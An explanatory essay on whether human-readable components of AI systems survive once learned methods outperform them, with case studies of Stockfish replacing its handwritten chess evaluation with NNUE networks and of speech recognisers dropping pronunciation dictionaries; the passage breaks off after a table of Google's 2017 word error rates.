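# Do human-legible model components survive when learned methods outperform them?

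## Legible components and the cost of keeping them

In artificial intelligence, a legible component is a part of a system that a trained person can read, follow and check. Examples include the rules older chess programs used to evaluate positions, the pronunciation dictionaries in speech recognisers, and the points tables that banks and hospitals use to rate risk. People wrote many of these parts by hand, from their knowledge of the subject. Methods that learn from data have since taken over much of the same work, often with better results, and what has happened to the legible parts varies greatly by field.

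Chess and consumer credit are near opposite extremes in whether human-legible components survive. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine, removed its handcrafted evaluation rules in version 16.1 and left neural networks to evaluate positions. Lenders still use scorecards, which add up points for facts such as the number of late payments. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, trains its credit models with logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and cites interpretability as a reason, as Zachary Lipton noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). The reasons for this difference bear on whether any readable part of today's far larger AI systems is likely to last.

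A component is a part of a system with its own input, output and job, which engineers could replace without rebuilding the rest. A chess engine's evaluation function, for example, takes a position and returns a number that measures who stands better, and the search through possible moves needs only that number. Handcrafted components are based on people's knowledge of the subject, even where a computer has tuned some of the figures. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, and nobody has written that behaviour down in human concepts. Handcrafted components are not always legible, because ten thousand interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow. An algorithm can also produce a legible component from a dataset, such as a list of rules short enough to memorise.

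### Three senses of legible

Lipton wrote his paper because researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Two of his distinctions apply directly to components.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. A ten-row scorecard easily qualifies. Size matters more than the type of model. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The test can be applied to the whole model or to a single decision. A tree with a thousand endpoints may involve only ten questions for any one case, so a clerk can check that decision without understanding the whole tree.

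Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree stands for patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) illustrates the benefit by retelling the case of a model built to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, so fewer of them had died. Researchers noticed this and, because the model was editable, could remove the asthma effect before anyone used the model to decide whom to admit. Meaningful parts can still mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model that predicts flu may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or weak immunity.

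The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats these properties as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. Under Lipton's definitions, a simulatable model need not be decomposable, because a person can add up three anonymous, heavily processed inputs on paper without knowing what the terms represent.

In the weakest sense, a component is legible if outsiders can audit its behaviour. A tester supplies inputs and compares the outputs with a standard, without looking inside. Lipton has no such category. His third kind of transparency concerns the training algorithm, for instance whether it provably converges to a unique solution. His closest category is the post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. Audits and post-hoc explanations both work on opaque models without reducing predictive performance. However,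 an audit covers only the cases someone thought to try, and Lipton warns that post-hoc explanations can be plausible and wrong.

### The interpretability tax

Keeping a component legible may reduce performance or require more compute. This interpretability tax is measured by comparing the best legible option with the best option of any kind. It resembles the "alignment tax", the added burden of making an AI system behave as intended. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike measured the performance part of that burden in two ways, as a drop in score and as the extra compute needed to recover the score. He counted compute used when the model runs, whereas legible models usually need most of their extra compute during training.

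For yes-or-no outcomes, a common score for measuring a drop in performance is AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The pneumonia model in Sankaran's account had an AUC of 0.857, so it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived about 86% of the time.

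In an invented example of the tax as a performance gap, a lender has records of 1,000 loans, 100 of which ended in default. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. A scorecard ranks 70,200 of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.78. A neural network trained on the same data with the same compute ranks 72,000 correctly, for an AUC of 0.80, so the tax is 0.02. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.50, so the scorecard keeps 0.28 of the network's 0.30 gain over guessing, or 93 percent. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a similar, much older result from the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. These percentages don't measure the cost in money, which depends on where the lender sets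 the cut-off and what a default costs.

The other form of the tax is a multiple of training compute. Suppose an opaque language model reaches a certain error rate after training on 10 billion words, while a legible model needs 40 billion words to match it and takes 1.5 times as long to process each word. The legible model then needs 4 × 1.5 = 6 times as much compute. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) measured both factors for a real design and put the total at 8 to 14 times for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

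Such a multiple exists only if the legible model can match the opaque one. If its error levels off above the opaque model's, no amount of compute closes the gap. It also matters whether the multiple grows with model size, because a builder can absorb a fixed factor as computing gets cheaper, but a rising one soon becomes unaffordable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report a small, fixed offset for their own design.

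Both forms leave out labour, which can be the larger expense when specialists have to choose the inputs and argue over the rules. Usage also varies. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretability tax" to mean the longer training time when an algorithm has to keep a model small.

### What can happen to a component

Suppose a mail provider has handwritten rules that score each message for signs of fraud, and its engineers then train a neural network that catches more fraud. The rules can meet six fates:

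- Deleted: the network takes over the same slot, with a message going in and a score coming out, and the engineers remove the rules.
- Merged into a larger network: the engineers train one network to do everything from the raw message to the final sorting. Something like fraud scoring may still go on inside it, but there is no separate score to inspect.
- Kept as an input: the rules still run, and the network receives their score along with the message.
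- Kept as a teacher: the rules label millions of old messages, and the network trains on those labels. After that the rules need not run.
- Kept as a checker: the network decides, but the rules can hold back its output, for example any message it has passed that asks for a password.
- Kept whole: the rules go on making the decision.

How much legibility remains varies a good deal with how the legible component is used. A component that checks the network's output can enforce a property of that output even when nobody understands how the network produced it. A component used as an input guarantees nothing about the output, since the network may learn to give it no weight. If the component is used as a teacher, the network learns its mistakes along with its knowledge.

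An opaque model can also be used to train a legible one. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) fits a weighted sum to the predictions of TabICLv2, an opaque model for data in tables. For each new case, the method uses TabICLv2's internal representations to find similar past cases and corrects the sum to suit them. The corrected sum makes the prediction, so a reader can see exactly what each input contributed. Across 386 evaluations, the method trailed TabICLv2 by only 1.1 percentage points. The legibility is partial, however, because the weights change from case to case and the reader cannot see why TabICLv2 represents those past cases as similar.

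### Two opposed expectations

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), expects methods that scale with computation to outperform those that rely on built-in human knowledge. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a recurring pattern. Researchers build what they know into their systems, which is satisfying and helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way. A breakthrough finally comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling price of computation. Available computing power looks fixed over the length of one research project, so human knowledge seems the only source of improvement. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power arrives, and the methods that can use it pull ahead. Sutton concedes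 that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but working on one takes time from the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In 1997, a program using deep search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed some twenty years later, with programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat entries built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Chess is weaker evidence about components, since he notes that learning played no big role in the 1997 program. The program won through search, which leaves open whether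 written evaluation rules had to be removed. Vision networks still keep some human design, notably convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image.

The results in *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes language models trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, fit his pattern well. The 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to structure and check its answers, while the one-trillion-parameter model did both without one. In contrast, *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) accepts that scale is necessary but argues that it does not explain recent progress by itself.

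Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, expects the opposite for a large class of problems. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, debt or prior arrests. For raw pixels or audio, she accepts that the choice of algorithm affects performance, though she is hopeful about legible designs for vision as well.

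Part of her case is a technical argument about what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy comes close to the best. Because data are finite, many different models may fit them almost equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. The weak point is "probably", since nothing guarantees a large set for any given problem. Finding the simple model can also be hard. Rudin's group searches for rule lists that minimise

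share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The builder thus decides in advance how much training accuracy to give up for brevity.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it, so this comparison does not test legible rules against a strong learned model. She also reports that interpretable methods predict rearrest about as well as standard machine learning methods, which is a more relevant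 comparison.

She adds that legibility can raise accuracy. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 percent. The team gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and reprocessing it. She doesn't consider an opaque model with a post-hoc explanation a substitute for a legible one. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and one that always agreed would make the original model unnecessary.

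Newer tests on tabular data give her qualified support. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Logistic regression comes close to XGBoost, a strong opaque method, on one dataset (0.701 against 0.716) but falls far behind on another (0.476 against 0.942). On that second dataset, a decision tree reaches 0.844 and the paper's own interpretable network reaches 0.878. Most of the apparent loss in accuracy there came from choosing the wrong legible model, but the network still trails XGBoost by 0.064.

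Sutton and Rudin disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Sutton objects to building human knowledge into systems, while Rudin defends models that people can read. A computer that searches through huge numbers of rule lists for the best short one satisfies both. Sutton's examples come from board games, sound and images, while Rudin's come mostly from tables. The question remains open for systems that take in raw text or sound but contain smaller jobs that someone could write down as rules.

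Sutton picked fields in which his pattern had held, and Rudin drew heavily on applications she had worked on, so neither set of cases is a random sample. Rudin warns that researchers tend to publish results on datasets where their own method wins, which makes the differences between algorithms look larger than they are. The histories of chess engines, speech recognisers, credit scorecards and clinical risk scores need similar caution, because they are well known in part for a dramatic replacement or a surprising survival. They can show how a component came to be deleted or kept, but counting them would not give an estimate of how often each outcome occurs.

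## How a neural network replaced handwritten evaluation in chess

A chess engine searches through possible continuations and uses an evaluation function to rate the positions where the search stops. Until 2020, Stockfish's developers wrote its evaluation function by hand, as rules about material, king safety, pawn structure and similar ideas, and tuned it through test games. Between 2020 and 2024, they replaced these rules with neural networks in stages but kept the search. They tested each of the main steps over tens of thousands of games, so chess has an unusually exact record of how much a legible component contributed when its replacement arrived.

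### Searching moves and rating positions

In *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks*, Lombardo (2024) builds an engine around minimax search, the standard method. Suppose White has two possible moves and Black has two replies to each. Positions are rated in pawns, and positive numbers favour White. The replies to White's first move lead to positions rated +0.3 and +0.4. Black would choose the lower one, so the move is worth +0.3. The replies to White's second move lead to −0.5 and +1.2, so it is worth −0.5 and White should play the first. A real search applies the same rule through many more layers of moves and replies.

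Once the engine has found the reply rated −0.5, White's second move must be worse than the first, whatever the other reply leads to. Alpha-beta pruning saves time by skipping such branches, which can't change the answer.

A search that stops in the middle of an exchange, for instance when a pawn is about to capture a queen, gives misleading ratings. Chess engines usually avoid this by following the captures at the end of each line until none remain, and only then calling the evaluation function.

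The engine calls its evaluation function an enormous number of times. In *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021), Stockfish 14 searched around 500 million positions before it found the forced checkmate in a famous puzzle, even after being given the first move. An evaluation function therefore has to be fast as well as accurate. If it takes twice as long, the engine examines roughly half as many positions in the same time, and more accurate ratings have to make up for the lost depth.

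### What the handwritten rules added up

The crudest evaluation counts material, with textbook weights of nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn (Cafiero 2026, *Chess*). In 1950, Claude Shannon described how to program a computer for chess. He wanted to count features such as pawn formation and mobility as well as material. He doubted that a simple and exact formula existed, and thought any chess principle probably had counterexamples.

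Stockfish's rules were much more detailed. A Stockfish source file from 2022 divides the evaluation into thirteen terms, including material, pawns, mobility, king safety, threats and space. Most weights have one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the engine blends the two totals according to the phase of the game. *PSQT (Piece-Square Tables)* (2026) describes an older version in which a pawn was worth 188 units in the middlegame and 248 in the endgame, a rise of about a third. A knight's value rose only from 753 to 832.

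The following example uses weights from the 2022 file. Material is equal, and everything not listed cancels out.

| Feature | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| White has a rook on a file with no pawns | +49 | +26 |
| White has a knight on an outpost (a square that a pawn protects and enemy pawns cannot attack) | +54 | +34 |
| That knight attacks six usable squares | +21 | +16 |
| Black's knight attacks only two | +12 | +31 |
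| Total | +136 | +107 |

Halfway between middlegame and endgame, the blended score is (136 + 107) / 2, or about 121 units in White's favour, before some final corrections for how winnable the position is. A player who disagrees with the score can find the line responsible. For example, if the rook has nothing to attack on its open file, 49 units is too high.

The handwritten rules scored king safety in two steps. They first added up a danger count, with 183 points for each weak square near the king and 1,071 if an enemy rook could safely give check, and subtracted 873 if the attacker had no queen. They then squared the count and divided it by 4,096 to get the middlegame penalty, so a count of 1,000 gave a penalty of 244 units and a count of 2,000 gave 976. Squaring reflected the idea that several modest threats to a king are worse together than they are separately.

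Stockfish could print all thirteen terms for almost any position, with separate columns for White and Black. The evaluation was decomposable in Lipton's sense, because each term stood for something a chess player would recognise. But it was much too long for anyone to simulate in full, and some of the tuned numbers were hard to interpret. For example, a knight attacking the area around the king had a weight of 76 and a queen only 14, partly because other lines of the formula also dealt with the queen.

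### How NNUE works

The replacement for handwritten evaluation is an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE, with the initials reversed). Nasu designed it for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *EUNN* (2018). The network that Stockfish adopted in August 2020 has a very large first layer, whose results the engine stores and reuses, followed by three small layers (*Stockfish NNUE*, archived wiki page).

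Each input is a yes-or-no fact that pairs a king's square with the kind and square of one other piece, such as "White's king is on g1 and a white knight is on f3". The input is 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it doesn't. There are ten kinds of other piece, five in each colour, so each king has 64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024 inputs. The extra 1 is a leftover from shogi. A position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so at most 30 of the facts about each king hold at once.

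Each input has a column of 256 weights learned in training. To compute the first layer for one king, the engine starts with 256 fixed numbers, called biases, and adds the columns of all the inputs that equal 1. It doesn't need to multiply, because a weight times 1 is just the weight. The engine keeps 256 of these sums for White's king and 256 for Black's, using the same weights for both, with the board turned round.

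When a piece moves, nearly all the facts stay the same. Nasu's update rule takes advantage of this:

new sums = old sums − columns of inputs that changed from 1 to 0 + columns of inputs that changed from 0 to 1.

Suppose White's king is on g1, Black's is on g8, and White's knight moves from f3 to e5. For White's king, the engine subtracts the column that pairs g1 with a white knight on f3 and adds the one that pairs g1 with a white knight on e5. It does the same for Black's king, using the columns for g8. A capture requires one more subtraction for each king. A king move takes more computation because it changes every pairing for that king. The forum thread *Don't understand NNUE* explains that the engine then has to recompute that king's sums from scratch.

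The later layers turn the 512 sums into one number. The engine first limits each sum to the range from 0 to 127 and lists the current player's sums before the opponent's, so that the evaluation can depend on whose turn it is. The next layer computes 32 weighted sums of these numbers, adds a bias to each, divides by 64 and applies the same limits. Another layer does the same with those 32 results to produce 32 more. The last layer combines these into one number, which the engine divides by 16 to get the network's evaluation.

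The limits let the network rate a knight on a given square highly in one position and give it no weight in another. Without them, all the layers would collapse into one weighted sum, and the knight would add the same amount wherever the pieces other than the king stood.

The network does all its arithmetic with integers. The first layer has 16-bit weights, and the later layers multiply 8-bit inputs, which range from 0 to 127, by 8-bit weights. An ordinary processor can work on many integers this short with a single instruction, so the network doesn't need a graphics card.

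The table below gives the number of operations for one quiet move (a move without a capture) by a piece other than the king, with all 32 pieces on the board. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation.

| Method | First layer | Later layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the stored sums | 1,024 | 17,440 | 18,464 |
| Add up the sums again, skipping zeros | 15,360 | 17,440 | 32,800 |
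| Multiply every input, zeros included | 21,004,288 | 17,440 | 21,021,728 |

An update uses two columns of 256 weights for each of the two kings, or 2 × 2 × 256 operations. A full recomputation uses 30 columns for each king, which takes fifteen times as many operations. The later layers take 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 1 operations either way.

By this count, skipping the zeros accounts for nearly all of the saving, and updating the sums removes only 44 percent of what is left. But the count understates the benefit of updating, because the first layer's 10.5 million weights take up about 21 megabytes, and fetching columns scattered across that much memory is slow. The later layers' weights take up about 17 kilobytes, so they fit in the processor's cache. Nasu made these layers small because the update rule doesn't apply to them.

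Some of NNUE's first layer resembles older chess programming. The programmer H. G. Muller observes in *Don't understand NNUE* that it amounts to a piece-square table, a list of values for each piece on each square, with a different version for each king position. Stockfish's handwritten rules also used piece-square tables, but their entries gave a piece's middlegame and endgame bonus. Each entry in NNUE has 256 unnamed numbers, which the later layers mix. A person can follow every step of the calculation without learning why the network scores one position higher than another.

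### From shogi to Stockfish

When Nasu introduced NNUE in shogi, most of the strongest programs already used machine learning, rather than handwritten rules, to set a weight for each arrangement of three pieces, and they rated a position by adding up the weights. Nasu objected that such a sum could not directly express that an arrangement was useful in one situation and pointless in another. He chose the network's size so that a program could examine about as many positions per second as before. His paper contained no experiments and referred readers to the results of an upcoming tournament.

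Hisayori Noda, a programmer known as Nodchip, put NNUE into Stockfish 10 in 2019 as a proof of concept. It attracted wide interest in the summer of 2020, when volunteers began training and testing networks. The network roughly halved Stockfish's search speed, but the engine became stronger.

Stockfish added the network to its main code on 6 August 2020 and published the results of two test matches against the handwritten evaluation. In the first, each side had ten seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. Over 60,000 games, the network version won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543. Counting each draw as half a point, it scored 63.0 percent.

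Chess players express such results in Elo, a rating scale on which a difference of D points implies

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Equal players have an Elo difference D of 0 and an expected score of 50 percent. The network's match score of 63.0 percent corresponds to D = 92.77 ± 2.1, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.232)) is 0.630. The second match gave each side twice as much time and eight processor threads instead of one. The network led by 89.47 ± 2.0 Elo over 40,000 games, so its advantage was nearly as large with more computation.

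Because these matches changed only the evaluation, they isolate how much playing strength the engine lost at that date by using a human-legible evaluation. A lead of 93 Elo is very large between two versions of the same engine. The developers still kept the handwritten rules at first, because a slower, more accurate evaluation isn't best for every position.

### The hybrid period

Later in August 2020, a patch limited the network to positions with fairly balanced material and used the handwritten evaluation for the rest. If one side is a rook ahead, a rough rating is usually enough, and the engine can use the time saved to search further. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the hybrid ran up to 10 percent faster and gained 20 Elo. Stockfish 12, released that September, included both evaluations and used the network by default. Against version 11, it typically won at least ten times as many game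 pairs as it lost.

In the 2022 source file, the hybrid engine called the handwritten rules only if material and piece placement heavily favoured one side. The threshold rose as moves passed without a capture or pawn move, so evaluation returned to the network if the stronger side was making no progress. Even when the rules ran, the engine kept their score only if it showed a lead of at least 297 units. According to a comment in the file, this arrangement was worth about 10 Elo.

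In July 2023, the maintainers removed the rules from the development version. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the note that accompanied the change, which reports three tests of 100,000 games each. At the shortest time control, the engine without the rules won 24,916 games, drew 49,492 and lost 25,592, which corresponds to a loss of 2.35 ± 1.1 Elo. The other tests gave losses of 1.74 ± 1.0 and 1.70 ± 0.9 Elo. The maintainers thought the rules would matter even less in longer games, but the three margins of error overlap too much for these results to confirm it.

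The gain of 93 Elo in 2020 came from matches that compared a network with the handwritten rules as the engine's main evaluation. The loss of 2 Elo in 2023 is not comparable, because those matches measured what the rules still contributed to an engine that already used a network for most positions. The estimated benefit of this hybrid fell from 20 Elo in 2020 to about 10 in the 2022 file and about 2 in 2023. The decline is clear, but its rate is uncertain because the estimates come from different versions and test conditions.

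The maintainers accepted the small loss because the rules made up roughly 25 percent of Stockfish's code. They had kept the rules in the code, unchanged, since version 12, partly because they hoped this would lead to new inputs for the network or improvements to the search. After five releases, that had not happened. They believed the handwritten evaluation was probably the best of its kind and saw little reason to keep maintaining it.

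A fast way to evaluate lopsided positions was still useful after the handwritten rules were removed. In September 2023, the developer Stéphane Nicolet added a quick evaluation that counted only material. Stockfish 16.1, the first full release without the handwritten rules, then introduced a small second network for positions that are easy to decide. The note on the rules' removal had mentioned a faster, less accurate network as a possible replacement.

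Stockfish 19, released in 2026, also removed the second, smaller network. This ended the use of a separate quick evaluation about three years after the handwritten rules were removed. The developers report that the engine became stronger in positions where the small network had done badly. The same release added inputs for pairs of pawns.

### The old evaluation as a teacher

The handwritten evaluation also helped to train its replacement. The first Stockfish networks learned from millions of positions, each scored by a moderately deep search that applied the handwritten evaluation at the end of each line. Training adjusted the network until it could predict that score from the position alone.

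Maharaj and colleagues call the resulting network a "search depth multiplier". Suppose a position contains a sequence that wins a pawn in three moves. The handwritten function may miss it when applied to that position alone, but a search finds the sequence and includes the extra pawn in the score. A network trained on many such scores can learn to recognise the pattern without searching. When the engine uses the network at the end of a new search, it also benefits from some of the earlier searching. This explains how the network could become much stronger than the handwritten function used to produce its training scores.

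The method produced wrong training scores when the rules misjudged a type of position and the search did not go far enough to expose the mistake. Stockfish's developers later obtained scores from another open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero. Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned from games against itself and used no handwritten evaluation. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the Leela team supplied billions of positions for the network in Stockfish 14, released in July 2021. By Stockfish 19, the training data had grown to hundreds of billions of positions, and the developers had rescored all of them with a strong Leela network.

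A learned model has therefore also replaced the handwritten evaluation in training new networks. AlphaZero's success suggests that handwritten rules were never strictly necessary for training. They were convenient because Stockfish already had a strong evaluation that could score positions on ordinary processors. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that one person or a small group could train a good network in a few days, without the large pool of computers that Leela's training required.

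### The dispute over removal

Some users had wanted to keep the handwritten evaluation from the start. In the forum thread *this will be the merge of a lifetime* (2020), Louis Zulli asked for a choice between the network, the hybrid and the handwritten evaluation. He pointed out that many users could not edit and recompile the code, and that not everyone wanted the highest possible rating in very short games.

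The argument returned when Stockfish removed its handwritten evaluation. Soszynski (2023), in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, opened a discussion by asking what the option to switch off the network now did, but that option no longer existed. A user named amchess, who develops the Stockfish variant ShashChess, called the removal a very bad idea. He accepted that the old evaluation was weaker, but argued that it was still better than any human and that its dozen or so factors matched the concepts in traditional strategy books. A player could compare its scores with the network's and study the positions where they differed.

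He also wanted to use the rules to create realistic weaker opponents. Stockfish's handicap mode makes random errors, more of them at lower ratings. With separate terms for king safety, mobility and so on, a programmer could instead switch off the terms for ideas that a player of a given strength would not yet understand. Rasmus Althoff, who moderated the forum, suggested training a network on games by players of the desired strength. amchess replied that the Maia project does this, but that it takes much more work than turning off a few terms.

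Another participant, syzygy, doubted that the old evaluation had ever produced human-like play. He thought it had always played like a typical computer and had improved every year. If the network broke old strategic principles and won, he argued, students of the game could rewrite their textbooks. He also noted that old versions of Stockfish and their source code remained available. That answer is fairly strong, since the rules had been frozen for almost three years and those in an old copy were still current. It is a weaker answer to Zulli's point about users who can't compile software, although they can still run a version that somebody else has compiled.

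The two sides agreed on much of the evidence. By amchess's own estimate, the old evaluation was about 200 Elo weaker than the network, which would give the network an expected score of 76 percent. But the old evaluation was still strong by other standards when the maintainers deleted it. The forum member Ben Krik ran Stockfish 16 without its network, judged it 30 to 40 Elo stronger in fast games than the last version before NNUE, and placed it among the top 15 engines.

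Most of the disagreement was about what Stockfish was for. Amchess complained that its developers cared only about playing strength, and said that grandmasters he knew found the comparison with the old evaluation very useful. Nobody in the discussion had measured how much players learned from that comparison, whereas the project accepted or rejected changes using a test of playing strength that could detect a difference of 2 Elo.

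In a later reply, syzygy argued that the official engine had never let users adjust the individual terms, so anyone who wanted to do that already needed a modified version. He thought keeping the handwritten evaluation in such a version would take little extra work, and that if future changes to Stockfish made it harder, that would show how much maintenance the official project had avoided. He later called the removal a judgement call, and found it difficult to justify spending the project's testing resources on code that didn't make the engine stronger. Amchess decided to keep the handwritten evaluation in ShashChess for its handicap mode and to use only the network for full-strength play.

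## How joint training removed the pronunciation dictionary from speech recognition

In chess engines, a network took over a job that remained a separate step, but in speech recognition the step itself disappeared. For decades, recognisers relied on a pronunciation dictionary, a file that lists the sounds of each word and that a person with some knowledge of phonetics can read and edit. Most current recognisers have no such file. A single network turns audio into spelling without looking up how words sound.

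### Four links from sound to words

Sainath, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2017), in *No Need for a Lexicon?*, describe the classical recogniser as an acoustic model followed by

D = C ∘ L ∘ G.

The acoustic model compares short slices of audio with a set of speech sounds, and D turns those sounds into a sentence. C, L and G are transducers, which read one kind of symbol and write another, and ∘ means that the output of one becomes the input of the next. C converts sounds that depend on their neighbours into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. L is the dictionary, which maps phonemes to words, and G is the language model, which assigns a probability to each sequence of words. The recogniser searches the combined graph for the path with the best total score.

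The table follows the phrase "call Rhys" through the chain. "Rhys" and "Reese" sound the same.

| Link | What happens to the phrase | What a person could check or change |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic model | One slice scores highly as the vowel "iy" after "r" and before "s" | Whether the best-scoring sounds match the recording |
| Context (C) | The sounds become k ao l r iy s | Which neighbouring sounds count as a different context |
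| Dictionary (L) | k ao l gives "call"; r iy s gives "Reese" or "Rhys" | Whether the name has an entry, and with the right sounds |
| Language model (G) | "Call Reese" wins because it is more common in the training text | The probability of "call Rhys" |

The last two links were the easiest to correct. A recogniser with no entry for "Rhys" could never output the name, however clearly someone said it. But engineers could add the word to the vocabulary and give it suitable probabilities in the language model, as *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) explains. They didn't need to retrain the acoustic model.

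The acoustic model was harder to read. It used a hidden Markov model (HMM), which treats each sound as a state that the speaker either stays in or leaves at every slice of audio, typically 10 milliseconds long. Fast and slow speech can then follow the same sequence of states. Originally, bell-shaped distributions called Gaussians described how each sound varied. One recogniser in *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (Hussein, Watanabe and Ali, 2021) had 100,000 Gaussians for 5,000 states. A person could see which sound the model assigned to a slice, but would learn little from the individual numbers behind that result.

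Pronunciation dictionaries took specialist labour, though people didn't write every entry. In *Supplementary Resources and Analysis for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Rossenbach, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) began with the public CMU dictionary, which covers about 124,000 English words. They kept the 95,000 that occurred in their training text and added other frequent words to reach 216,000. A program trained on the CMU entries predicted the pronunciations of the added words, which made up more than half of the finished dictionary, but a person could still read and correct each entry.

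### A neural network inside the chain

Neural networks replaced the Gaussians first. A network estimated how well each slice of audio matched each sound, while the HMM, the dictionary and the language model stayed in place. Speech engineers call this a hybrid system. To train the network, they needed to know which sound occurred in each slice. They often used an older Gaussian system to work this out from recordings with known transcripts, so, as in chess, the old component helped to train its replacement.

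Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, credit deep learning with cutting word error rates by more than half in about a decade. The word error rate (WER) is

(substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words actually spoken.

Writing "call Reese" for "call Rhys" is one substitution in two words, or a word error rate of 50 percent. The move to hybrid systems reduced legibility only slightly, because the network replaced the part of the chain that was already hardest to interpret. A person could still read the phonemes, the dictionary entries and the word probabilities.

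### Training without an alignment

The next step was to train one network, which engineers call an end-to-end model, to do the whole conversion from audio to text. This raises an alignment problem. A two-second recording of "call Rhys" has 200 slices, but the text has nine characters, counting the space. The text doesn't show which slices belong to which letter, and the "h" in "Rhys" has no sound of its own.

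Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) solves this by adding a blank symbol, written here as "–". For every slice, the network gives a probability to each letter and to the blank. A fixed rule turns a sequence of these symbols into text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. Prabhavalkar and colleagues use the word "see" as an example. The ten-slice sequence

s – – e e – e e – –

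first becomes s – e – e –, and then "see". The blank between the two groups of "e" is essential, since the rule would otherwise merge them and produce "se".

Many sequences give the same word. With five slices, there are seven ways to write "see", including s s e – e, s e – – e and – s e – e. CTC adds up the probabilities of all of them:

P(text given audio) = sum, over every sequence that gives the text, of P(symbol 1) × P(symbol 2) × … × P(symbol T),

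where T is the number of slices. Training raises this total for the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins.

The multiplication assumes that the symbols are independent of each other once the audio is known. A CTC network that has just output "Rhy" therefore can't use those letters to help choose the next one. Later designs removed this restriction by feeding the letters already output back into the network.

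A network trained with CTC can output either phonemes or letters, so CTC did not by itself make the dictionary unnecessary. Researchers had to train similar networks on both to find out whether the dictionary still helped.

### Google's test of the dictionary

Sainath and colleagues ran this comparison at Google in 2017. They trained their networks on 15 million American English voice searches, about 12,500 hours of audio, with artificial noise added. All the networks used a design called Listen, Attend and Spell. It learns which parts of the recording to use for each output symbol and takes earlier symbols into account.

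One version predicted 44 phonemes and a marker for the end of a word. A handmade dictionary and a separate language model then turned its best phoneme sequences into words. The other version predicted letters, digits and punctuation, which only had to be joined to form text. The researchers also tried a larger network with four attention mechanisms instead of one, so it could use several parts of the recording at once.

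The researchers trained separate models for other varieties of English on about 27,500 hours of speech, using the weaker architecture. The table gives the word error rate (WER) in each test, in percent.

| Test | Phonemes and dictionary | Spelling |
|---|---|---|
| American English, weaker architecture | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| American English, stronger architecture | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| India | 31.6 | 18.4 |
| Britain | 18.1 | 14.1 |
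| South Africa | 18.6 | 13.8 |
| Nigeria and Ghana | 39.0 | 34.5 |
| Kenya | 24.8 | 19.9 |

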